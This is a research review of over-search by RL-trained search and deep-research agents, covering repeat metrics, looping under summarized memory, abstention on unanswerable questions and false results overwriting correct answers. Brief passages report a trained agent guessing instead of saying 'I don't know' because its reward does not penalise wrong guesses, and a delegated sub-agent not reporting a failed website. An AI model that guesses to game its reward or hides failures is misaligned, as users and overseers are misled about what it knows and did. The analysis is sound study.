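| Instruction-tuned, GRPO | 40.2 / 40.2 | 12.5 / 6.3 | 34.3 / 30.2 | 11.6 / 11.6 |

The higher-confidence group did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. The average difference was about 1.9 percentage points. The largest difference, on Bamboogle, is doubtful because 12.5% isn't a possible score on 125 questions with one response each. That comparison may cover only part of the dataset.

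These results link confident queries to correct answers, but they don't show that uncertainty causes over-search. The measure captures the model's confidence in a query's wording, which may have little to do with whether it needs to search. A model with no information about a person can still write "Maro Ajemian occupation" with high confidence if the name appears in the question, and a single unusual word can lower the measured confidence of a necessary query. When Wu and colleagues trained an agent to prefer confident queries, its over-search rate fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, so low confidence in wording probably explains little of the over-search.

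Another possibility is that the model has some information about what it knows but doesn't use it when deciding whether to search. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested four general-purpose models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had Search-R1-style training. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly without tools in all ten attempts. They then gave the models a search tool and asked them 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

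The models reportedly searched on 17% to 34% of the questions they knew the answers to and on 26% to 43% of the others. They were poor at choosing when to search, but they searched on fewer than half the questions in either group. These rates are a rough baseline for models without search training, and they make it more likely that training produced the near-100% search rates of outcome-trained agents. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and prompts differed.

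Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to find out whether the models had the relevant information. One predicted whether a question needed a tool, and another predicted whether the model would use one. Both were often accurate, but in the later layers, just before the model began its response, they relied on almost unrelated patterns. In most of the wrong decisions, the first classifier had correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model acted differently. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found a usable signal. Steering each response according to a similar classifier balanced accuracy and tool use better than prompting did.

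The signal was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic, and a classifier's ability to extract information doesn't prove that the model can use it when deciding. Neither paper tested agents trained like Search-R1. If the finding applies to them, an outcome reward does little to train them to use the signal, because searching on a question they can already answer normally earns the same reward as skipping the search.

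### When one more search is worth it

Some extra searches are sensible given what the agent knows at the time. Suppose it has a candidate answer with probability p of being correct. If the answer is wrong, another search will correct it with probability f. If it is right, the search will mislead the agent into changing it with probability s. The search then changes the expected reward by

Δ = (1 − p)f − ps.

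Searching again raises the expected reward whenever Δ is positive, which is the same as

p < f / (f + s).

The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Situation | p | f | s | Change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain memory, good search engine | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.170 |
| Probable answer, useful check | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 | +0.012 |
| Probable answer, more misleading results | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.015 |
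| Same query again, same results | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, 1,000 checks would correct 30 answers, spoil 18 and leave 952 unchanged. In hindsight, most of these searches would count as redundant, yet the agent should still make them to maximize its expected reward. It should keep checking until it is about 94% sure. A penalty of more than 0.012 per search would make the check not worthwhile, but an outcome reward has no search penalty, so any expected gain is enough to justify searching.

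The same reasoning applies to the first search. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Search-R1 answered 39.4% of questions correctly with search and 27.6% from memory. If it couldn't tell which questions it could answer correctly from memory, and searches carried no penalty, it would earn the most reward by searching every time.

The follow-up study's experiments with different search engines fit this account. The agent that received random passages stopped searching, as it should when f is close to zero. The agent with the keyword engine searched more and more. Jin and colleagues measured that engine's average recall, a measure of how much relevant material it finds, at 17.6%, compared with 30.4% for the standard engine. After a poor result, p stays low and a different query may still help. These trends show that agents respond to how useful searching is, but they don't show whether the extra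 searches were checks on a probable answer or second attempts after a failed search.

However, checking doesn't explain exact repeats of a query, and it explains only some of the other extra searches. In the comparison of algorithms, the PPO agent's second search on single-fact questions didn't make it more accurate than the REINFORCE agent, so the search probably corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Rewarding only correct answers would neither encourage nor discourage such a search.

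### The prompt and the training questions

Search-R1's prompt lets the model search as many times as it wants. This could encourage extra searches early in training, which could then persist because an outcome reward doesn't penalize them. But the prompt also instructs the model to search if it lacks some knowledge, and a model that followed that instruction would skip unnecessary searches.

The experiments described here don't isolate the effect of telling the agent it can search without limit. Xu and colleagues compared prompts with and without a requirement to reason before each action, but both allowed unlimited searches. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, but its software limits the agent to four turns. A simple test would be to delete the sentence allowing unlimited searches, or replace it with the true limit, and train the agent again.

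The training questions are a more likely cause of the extra searches. On NQ and HotpotQA, the two datasets used to train Search-R1, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answers less than 20% of the test questions correctly without search, while the trained agent answers more than 40% correctly. The agent often answers incorrectly even when it searches, but searching seldom does worse than answering from memory. The agent therefore encounters few cases where not searching is clearly better.

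Adding more questions that the model can answer from memory might reduce unnecessary searches. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a system, IKEA, that trains on a balanced mix of questions the model can and can't answer unaided. But IKEA also rewards correct answers more if they take fewer searches, and its prompt encourages the model to use its memory, so its results can't show what the balanced mix would achieve alone.

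Lin and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They used a training set split evenly between easy and hard questions, and the agent they trained with Search-R1's method still searched almost every time. That agent probably used the balanced set, and if so, including easier questions is not enough to keep an agent answering from memory. This result would be expected, since GRPO's advantages are zero on questions the agent already knows.

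## Do deep-research agents repeat their searches?

Deep-research agents rarely send nearly the same query twice in a row, but most of their searches turn up nothing new. In the most detailed study, which covered six agents answering hard research questions, near-identical queries made up 0% to 5% of consecutive pairs, while 78% to 94% of searches added no new evidence. Looser definitions of repetition give higher rates, up to about a third of consecutive queries in one large search log. Agents repeat themselves much more when software shortens the record of their earlier steps, though the best evidence for this comes from coding tasks.

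### Three tests for a repeated search

An agent that makes two searches can repeat itself only once, but an agent that makes 30 produces 29 pairs of consecutive queries and 435 pairs in all. The amount of repetition a test finds therefore depends on which pairs it compares and how similar two queries must be to count as a repeat.

The simplest test measures word overlap. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compare each query with the one before it:

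overlap = (words in both queries) / (words in either query).

They call the second query a repeat if the overlap is at least 0.85, and a pivot to a new angle if it is below 0.25. In between, they assume the agent has added or dropped a condition. The threshold for a repeat is strict. Adding one word to a five-word query gives an overlap of 5/6, or 0.83, which is just too low to count as a repeat. Replacing one word counts only if the queries have at least 13 words.

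Alternatively, a language model can judge whether two queries are the same search. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) told their judge to ignore only differences in word order, formatting and synonyms. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) used a looser definition of repetition that includes paraphrases. One of their examples is "Handi-Snacks parent company" followed by "Who owns Handi-Snacks". These queries share only one of their five distinct words, so the word-overlap rule would class the second as a new angle.

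*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a repeat only if the agent makes exactly the same tool call and gets exactly the same result. It compares each call with every earlier one, so it would catch a query that the agent sends at step 5 and again at step 25, which the tests on consecutive queries would miss. Requiring the same result excludes sensible retries, such as checking something again after it has changed.

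The units also differ, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues report the share of query pairs that are repeats, while Chen and colleagues report the share of runs that contain at least one repeat. The share of runs can be much larger. For example, if 1% of consecutive query pairs were repeats, and each repeat were independent of the others, about 25% of 30-search runs would contain at least one.

### Six agents on BrowseComp-Plus

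In August 2026 Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Each agent could search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, getting five results per search, and could open any document in full. Because all the agents used the same retriever and collection, differences in what they found had to come from their queries.

Human annotators had already labelled the documents relevant to each question, an average of 6.1, and marked which of these contain enough information to work out the answer, an average of 2.9. The researchers could therefore use these labels, rather than a language model, to check whether each search found a relevant document. They used GPT-4o to check whether the final answers were correct.

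| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Queries per search turn | Repeats | Pivots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 1.87 | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 1.01 | 0.8% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 1.49 | 0.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.74 | 0.4% | 44.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 1.00 | 1.5% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 46.6% |

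The most accurate agent made the fewest searches, and the least accurate agent made the most. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents that an agent had retrieved by its 25th search.

The agents that repeated themselves more also tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Six agents are too few to support a general claim, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe the six-agent correlations as descriptive. If repeat rates were unrelated to accuracy, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur about 6% of the time (in 42 of the 720 possible orderings of six agents). The researchers also tried several other measures of search behaviour, which makes one strong correlation less surprising.

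Repeats were also too rare to waste many searches directly. At a rate of 5%, gpt-oss-120b made roughly 1.6 repeats per question, and the other agents averaged less than half a repeat. Tongyi DeepResearch's rate first appeared to be 4.8%, but most of its repeats were badly formatted calls that the software had rejected. When the researchers excluded these, the rate fell to 1.5%.

The three agents with the lowest repeat rates often sent several queries in the same turn. This may have reduced repetition, because an agent that writes two queries at once can't use the second to retry the first after a disappointing result.

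Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared agents on the same question to control for difficulty. An agent whose share of repeated searches was one standard deviation higher was 1.9 percentage points less likely to find a document containing the answer. But this link was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for general differences between the agents, so it may only reflect that weaker agents repeat more searches.

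They then ran four of the agents on 200 questions using the live web. GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate (64.0%) and made the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. This time the mix of repeats, pivots and smaller changes was the same in correct and incorrect runs. This is further reason not to treat repetition as a cause of wrong answers.

### Most searches add no new evidence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each agent's searches led to a relevant document that the agent had not retrieved before. They counted any documents the agent opened before its next search as part of the same search. Only 6% to 23% of searches led to a new relevant document, depending on the agent. Another 20% to 29% led to relevant documents, but only ones the agent had already retrieved, and 50% to 70% led to no relevant documents.

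In the median run, an agent found its last new piece of evidence after 3 to 9 searches, then made between 1 (GLM 5.1) and 19 (gpt-oss-120b) more. The researchers call these later searches the "wasted tail". They estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved at most 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, and a limit of 40 at most 97% to nearly 100%. Both estimates assume that an agent would have given the same answer if it had stopped earlier.

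Much of this tail isn't over-search as defined here, because the agent still needed a document that contained the answer. Incorrect runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and in 48% to 64% of them the agent never found such a document. A rule that stopped the search would not have helped the agent find one.

The label "no new evidence" also covers some useful searches. One question gave clues about a US state and asked for its bird. Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states and capitals one after another, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, until it reached Idaho and correctly answered the mountain bluebird. A search that rules out Texas is useful even if it returns nothing about Idaho. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches to Kimi's 37, but it misread a clue, settled on a state in India and got the answer wrong.

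Between 58% and 74% of the searches made after an agent first found a document containing the answer added no new evidence. This is a closer measure of redundant search, but it is still an upper estimate because some of those searches may have been reasonable checks.

### Agents that stop making progress

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues studied seven agents in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (August 2026), using BrowseComp-Plus and two other collections, one of translated news and one of legal documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, they also asked each agent for an answer after every step, on a separate branch so that this did not affect the main run. The agent could decline to answer if it had too little evidence.

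On all three collections, the agents found most of their relevant documents in the first few steps, and later steps added little. Four of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy early and then kept searching. AgentCPM-Explore tended to stop once it had the right answer, while GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch improved gradually throughout. Average accuracy can rise gradually even when individual runs don't progress steadily, because an agent may solve some questions at step 10 and others at step 60 while making no progress in between.

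Soudani and colleagues measured stagnation, not repeated queries, but their case studies show that an agent can repeat a search in different words. In one run, the agent tried to find out where the film director Gregory Hoblit went to university, which no document in the collection recorded. It searched for his name with "attended", then "education", then "alma mater", and continued in this way for about 30 steps. Any two of these three queries have an overlap of at most 0.5, so the word-overlap rule would not count any of them as a repeat.

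They then added a controller, a separate program that tracks signs of stagnation, including the share of new documents in the latest results and the similarity between consecutive queries. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether to let the agent continue, give it a new query or make it answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller cut searches by an average of 14 per question while accuracy rose by about 3 points. Tongyi DeepResearch changed the most. Its searches fell from 77.8 to 33.6 per question, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%.

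These gains don't prove that the agents could simply have skipped the missing searches, because the controller also supplied better queries. In one successful run, it suggested looking at Greece under military rule after the agent had stalled on general queries about actresses on trial. In another run, it stopped the agent during a final check, and the agent then left the film's title out of its answer and got the question wrong.

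The two studies also report different search counts for the same agent. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 28 searches per question in the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues and 77.8 in those by Soudani and colleagues, although both used the same 830 questions. The studies used different retrievers and limits, so the counts reflect those choices as well as the agent.

### Repetition in 14 million search requests

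Ning and colleagues analysed 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on agents, from June to December 2025. They divided the requests into 3.97 million sessions. They used GPT-5 nano to classify every change from one query to the next in a sample of about 113,000 sessions with 2 to 10 queries each.

About 32% of the changes from one query to the next were repetitions. The rate was 33.7% in fact-seeking sessions, 22.9% in how-to sessions and 18.2% in sessions that called for analysis. In fact-seeking sessions, the rate rose as the session went on, reaching 42.68% by step 9. On average, a repeated query shared 78% of its results with the previous query, compared with 7% for a query that explored a different aspect of the topic.

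Ning and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of waste. The logs don't record whether the agent answered correctly, and repetition could reflect a stalled search, a deliberate check or a constraint in the client's software. The rate could also rise over time without any agent becoming more repetitive, because only sessions that last long enough contribute to the figure for step 9, and agents that are stuck probably have longer sessions.

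Some of the repetition may come from several agents working on the same question in parallel. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of more than 7,000 sessions each, which suggests large automated experiments. Researchers often run several attempts at the same question at once, as GRPO training does. Ning and colleagues built sessions by adding each query to the most closely related open session from the same address, so two parallel attempts could end up in one session and look like a single agent repeating itself. Ning and colleagues removed extreme bursts of repeated queries and checked 100 sessions by hand for coherence, but a merged session would still look coherent because all its queries concern the same question.

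The sessions are also short for deep research, averaging about four queries in the labelled sample. The study covers more automated searching than any other here, but it provides little evidence about agents that make dozens of searches.

### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In November 2026 Stojanovska and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The questions were about simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Either a single agent did all the searching, or an orchestrator agent that couldn't search passed each item to another copy of the model that could.

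Of 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item, the judge classified 9% as the same search. In one pair, gpt-oss-120b followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". The judge's decisions matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 102 sampled pairs.

The rate of repeated searches was 7% for single agents and 11% with delegation. GPT-5 accounted for most of the difference, with a rate of 8% on its own and 19% when it delegated. The Qwen model repeated searches most often, reaching 31% on questions about Nobel Prize winners.

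This rate leaves out repetition across delegated tasks, because Stojanovska and colleagues compared only queries within a single task. The orchestrator sometimes delegated the same task again, even after receiving a correct answer. GPT-5 did this for up to 54% of tasks on one set of questions about economic growth. Each new copy of the model starts without any record of earlier searches, so it can easily run into the same problem as a previous copy. In one case, a copy couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

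Telling the models not to repeat themselves made little difference. On the book questions, the share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

Each delegated task allowed only two web searches, so these were not long-running agents. Stojanovska and colleagues also supplied their own search tool, so they did not test the research products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

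### Shortened memory causes repeated actions

Long runs produce more text than an agent can process at once, so its software often replaces older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues tested whether this makes agents repeat themselves. Their main tests used CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves by calling functions one at a time, and didn't involve web search. In one example the agent has to count groups of servers on a grid. It asks for the next unvisited server three times and gets the same location each time, because it never marks that server as visited.

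Chen and colleagues call such a repeat a loop. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one loop. For the Gemini models, this percentage covers only tasks long enough to trigger a summary.

| Model | Full history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
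| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Summaries increased looping in every model except Llama. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and made two versions of each history, one with the agent's latest tool call and its result and one without them. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the history included it and 48.8% of the time when it didn't. The versions were otherwise identical, so this is direct evidence that losing the record of a call causes repetition.

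Keeping the record doesn't eliminate looping, however. Even with its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit list of past actions to the summaries, the agent looped in 52% to 63% of runs, depending on the format.

Runs with loops also failed more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't, though harder tasks may cause both loops and failures. Looser forms of repetition didn't follow this pattern. With its full history, Qwen3-8B made near-duplicate calls more often on tasks it solved than on tasks it failed.

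Deep-research agents may have the same problem, but they don't all lose the same information. MiroThinker, for example, keeps its old queries after losing their results, whereas Chen and colleagues removed both the call and the result. MiroThinker could therefore be less likely to repeat searches than you would expect from the CodeGym figures.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues reduced looping with a method that needs no correct answers or human labels. They search an agent's past runs for loops. Each time, they take the repeated action as a bad example, y⁻, and the first later action that breaks the loop as a good one, y⁺. They then train the model to prefer the good action given the same history x, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

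L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an action, π₀ is the probability from the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as training raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with the original model.

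With 8,000 such pairs, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. The average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while the success rate stayed about the same (25.1% before, 25.9% after). Looping fell partly because the agent finished sooner, but the agent also looped less at any given point in a run. Between steps 5 and 9, for example, the share of steps that were loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

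The training has to include the bad examples. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate only the good actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When software blocked repeated calls, the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

Training on coding tasks can also teach an agent to repeat fewer searches in web research. On BrowseComp-Plus, the original Qwen3-8B looped in 22.4% of runs. Training on the coding pairs alone cut this to 6.4%, and adding pairs from other kinds of task cut it to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy.

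### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Soudani and colleagues list gpt-oss, GLM, Tongyi DeepResearch and AgentCPM-Explore among agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the BrowseComp-Plus comparison, gpt-oss-120b had the highest repeat rate and GLM 5.1 had the lowest. Soudani and colleagues classify GLM based on a report about an earlier version, but if GLM 5.1 was also trained this way, reinforcement learning doesn't lead to frequent repetition by itself. Two of the agents that stagnated were workflows built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they don't include in the reinforcement-learning group. They group agents by how the workflow came about, so Claude itself may still have been trained with reinforcement learning.

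The other studies provide less evidence about whether outcome rewards cause repetition. Ning and colleagues couldn't see which models sent the requests in their logs. Stojanovska and colleagues compared finished models without varying their training. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to penalize loops, which cut the looping rate on CodeGym to 15.0%, but they did not train an agent with a reward for task success alone. Their results therefore show only that a penalty can reduce repetition.

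These studies cannot show whether reinforcement learning causes repeated searches, because the agents also differ in size, training data, memory and tools. None of the studies tests the same deep-research agent before and after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues came closest with a much smaller agent, and training it with an outcome reward reduced the overlap between its searches.

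## Do extra searches help or harm the answer?

The first search usually makes a correct answer more likely. Later searches use more compute but, on average, add little accuracy. Searching can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know" when a question has no answer. Accuracy, compute use and the rate of appropriate "I don't know" answers need to be measured separately, because one can improve while another gets worse.

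### A test where half the questions have no answer

Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, measured all three in a study published in January 2026 and revised in March. They built a benchmark called OverSearchQA, which contains 594 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into three groups:

- 146 ask about something nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
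- 192 rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- 256 leave out necessary information. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state.

The answerable questions are similar to the unanswerable ones in length and subject. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes saying "I don't know", correcting the false premise or asking for clarification.

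Nine models attempted the questions with and without a search tool. With search, their average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their reported rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes; in percentage points, they are 13.3 and 7.0. The 7.0-point fall seems slightly too large, because the nine models' individual abstention scores without search average 53.6%, which makes the fall about 6 points.

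Most of the average fall in abstention with search comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by an average of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. The average is therefore weaker evidence that search generally harms abstention than it first appears. Search made every model better at answerable questions. The scoring is also imperfect, as a language model judged the responses and a human annotator agreed with it on 84 of 100 sampled responses to unanswerable questions.

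One example shows how a search can make an answer worse. Xie and colleagues asked Kimi K2 for the coordinates of Atlantis. Without searching, it replied that nobody has ever confirmed a location, but after one search it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania.

The retrieved documents may explain this. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when none did. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer, since reference works mostly record what people know.

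### Tokens Per Correctness

Xie and colleagues' cost measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is the average cost of each correct response. For a set of questions,

TPC = (total cost of all questions) / (number of correct responses),

and the cost of one question is

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads (including retrieved text), and s is the number of searches. Correct abstentions count as correct responses. A lower TPC is better.

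The table shows a calculation for ten questions, with invented numbers.

| Searches per question | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost per question | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 6 | 250 |
| 1 | 150 | 1,000 | 900 | 7 | 1,286 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 7 | 2,429 |

The second search is wasted here because it produces no more correct responses, yet it only doubles TPC, while the first search multiplies it by five. A rise in TPC therefore indicates over-search only if accuracy has also stopped improving. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable amount of searching depends on the purpose, since a medical question may justify more searches than a casual chat.

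The weight of 500 tokens per search is also probably too low. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. Using that figure would raise the TPC for one search in the table from 1,286 to about 12,400.

### Allowing up to 19 searches

Xie and colleagues tested extra searches most directly by giving OpenAI's o4-mini the same questions with search limits from 0 to 19. This experiment used o4-mini's own search tool, so its costs aren't comparable with those of the nine-model test. Combined accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on answerable questions and the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones.

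| Search limit | Combined accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.80% | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at a limit of about seven searches. The combined figures imply that it rose from 62.5% with no search to about 74% with a limit of 19. Over the same range, the rate of correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, a drop of about 36 questions out of 594.

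Raising the search limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled the cost of a correct response. Combined accuracy fell by 0.8 points, or roughly ten questions, which could be chance. For this model, the later searches mostly wasted money and may have made it worse at abstaining.

### Reasoning effort, noisy sources and long conversations

Xie and colleagues also varied how much o4-mini reasoned. From the lowest setting to the highest, TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 0.5 points, and correct abstention fell by 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning may encourage over-search. But TPC counts the tokens the model writes while reasoning, so it would rise even if the number of searches stayed the same.

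Poor sources affected TPC more than accuracy. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, average TPC across six models rose from 733 to 2,607, which they attribute to additional searches. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention hardly changed. Some of the additional searches may therefore have been successful retries that kept accuracy from falling further.

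Earlier questions can also affect whether a model abstains. In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on a final unanswerable question if the previous questions all had answers. If none of them did, its abstention rate stayed stable or rose slightly. Xie and colleagues call this a snowball effect, in which search habits carry over from one turn to the next. TPC rose in every type of conversation, but longer conversations also give the model more text to read, so the rise isn't necessarily due to extra searches.

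### Deep research and the effect of reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues compared three OpenAI systems, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and o4-mini-deep-research. O4-mini-deep-research had the highest accuracy on answerable questions and the lowest abstention rate. Its TPC was about 38,900, or 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. The systems differ in their underlying models, training, tools and amount of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

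*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ReSearch, an agent that other researchers had trained from it with GRPO. Both were told to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 multi-hop questions, accuracy rose from 41.25% before training to 51.25% after, while the rate of "I don't know" responses fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. The trained agent gave about 12 fewer such responses, eight more correct answers and four more wrong ones.

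ReSearch's reward helps explain why the agent became less willing to admit ignorance. Answering "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer in the right format, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. Reinforcement learning is therefore a likely cause of the change, but this doesn't show that extra searches were responsible. All 80 questions also had answers, unlike half of those in OverSearchQA.

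### A correct answer overwritten

Searching further can also replace an answer that was already correct. In the appendix to *KnowGPO*, Chen and colleagues describe a question about a 2014 article by Emily Midkiff on dragons in children's literature. It asks which word the article quotes from two authors who disliked the way such books depict dragons. The answer is "fluffy", and an agent trained with ordinary GRPO had found it by step 8. The agent then continued for four more turns:

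1. It decided to look for further evidence. Its queries included "Midkiff dragons softened" and "Midkiff dragons satirized", and they returned a blog post about a trend to "soften and satirize" dragons.
2. It wondered whether these were the quoted words and searched for "softened". It found the same blog post again, but no quotation from either author.
3. It searched for both words again and found only more paraphrases.
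4. It answered "softened", which is wrong.

While trying to confirm "fluffy", the agent introduced a competing answer by putting "softened" into a query before it had seen the blog post. It then mistook a paraphrase for evidence.

Chen and colleagues blame the lack of a signal to stop. But the agent they trained with KnowGPO also searched to confirm its answer to this question. It looked up the original texts by the two authors, found "fluffy" in both, and stopped. The two agents differed in what they checked as well as when they stopped. A single example can't show how often extra searches turn correct answers into wrong ones.

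Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often false search results displace correct answers. For 418 factual questions, they rewrote real search results to support a plausible wrong answer. On questions that a model had answered correctly without search in at least two of three attempts, the false answer replaced the correct one 56.4% of the time, averaged over 14 models. For four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the rate was 33% to 40%. For example, all 14 models correctly answered without search that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after searching.

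These rates apply only when search results are wrong, and they don't measure how often that happens. If 5% of searches returned a convincing falsehood, a model with the average rate would lose about 3% of its correct answers. An unnecessary search therefore uses extra resources and risks losing a correct answer, and the size of that risk depends on the search engine.

### Do confirming searches catch errors?

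In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a controlled test of whether searching corrects a mistaken answer. They placed an answer in the conversation, worded as the agent's own uncertain guess, then let the agent search. The wrong answers mostly came from the same model's earlier attempts without search. The table shows final accuracy on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus.

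| Agent | No starting answer | Wrong starting answer | Correct starting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 29% | 26% | 46% |
| Nemotron | 13% | 19% | 34% |

Searching corrected 26% of Qwen3.5's wrong starting answers and 19% of Nemotron's. But when the agents started with the correct answer, they finished with it less than half the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean that searching lost correct answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones. By the earlier rule for when another search is worthwhile, Qwen3.5 should search only if its answer has less than about a one-in-three chance of being right.

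That result probably exaggerates the harm. The scoring counted a missing or badly formatted answer as wrong, so some agents may have run out of searches without rejecting the correct answer. The researchers supplied the correct answers, and an agent might be less likely to abandon one it remembered. The questions are also very hard, and confirming a simple fact should be much easier.

In a smaller experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave the agents passages containing the decisive evidence before they began, so any search was redundant or at best a check. Qwen3.5 still made about eight searches per run. It answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs (88%), almost the same as its 89% with the same passages and no search tool.

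Nemotron also scored 89% without a search tool, but only 41% with one (21 of 51 runs). In 19 runs it kept searching until its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. Accepting answers that the scorer had rejected for their formatting would raise the correct runs only from 21 to 25. The results with and without search came from separate experiments, so other differences in setup may have contributed to the gap. Still, redundant searching seems to have badly hurt Nemotron, while similar searching barely affected the other agent.

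Extra steps also had mixed results in fact-checking. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a method that adapts its searches to each claim. It changed the evidence for about four in five claims but made as many verdicts wrong as it corrected. A validation step in the same study changed 37 verdicts, making 20 worse and six better.

### The case for trying again

An agent that always stopped after its first search would miss many answers. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, GLM 5.1 found a document containing the answer within five searches on 52% of questions, and Tongyi DeepResearch on 29%. By the end of their runs, the six agents had found one on 60% to 86% of questions. Most of these successes came within 25 searches, so the agents had good reason to continue after five failed searches but much less after 25.

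Searches can also catch facts that have changed. A model trained while Olaf Scholz was Germany's chancellor may recall his name reliably, but it would need a search to find that someone else now holds the office. Of the 418 questions Yang and colleagues used, 271 concern facts that change slowly or quickly. Tests with Search-R1's fixed copy of Wikipedia can't measure the benefit of checking whether an answer is still current, so a search that looks unnecessary in those tests could be sensible on the live web.

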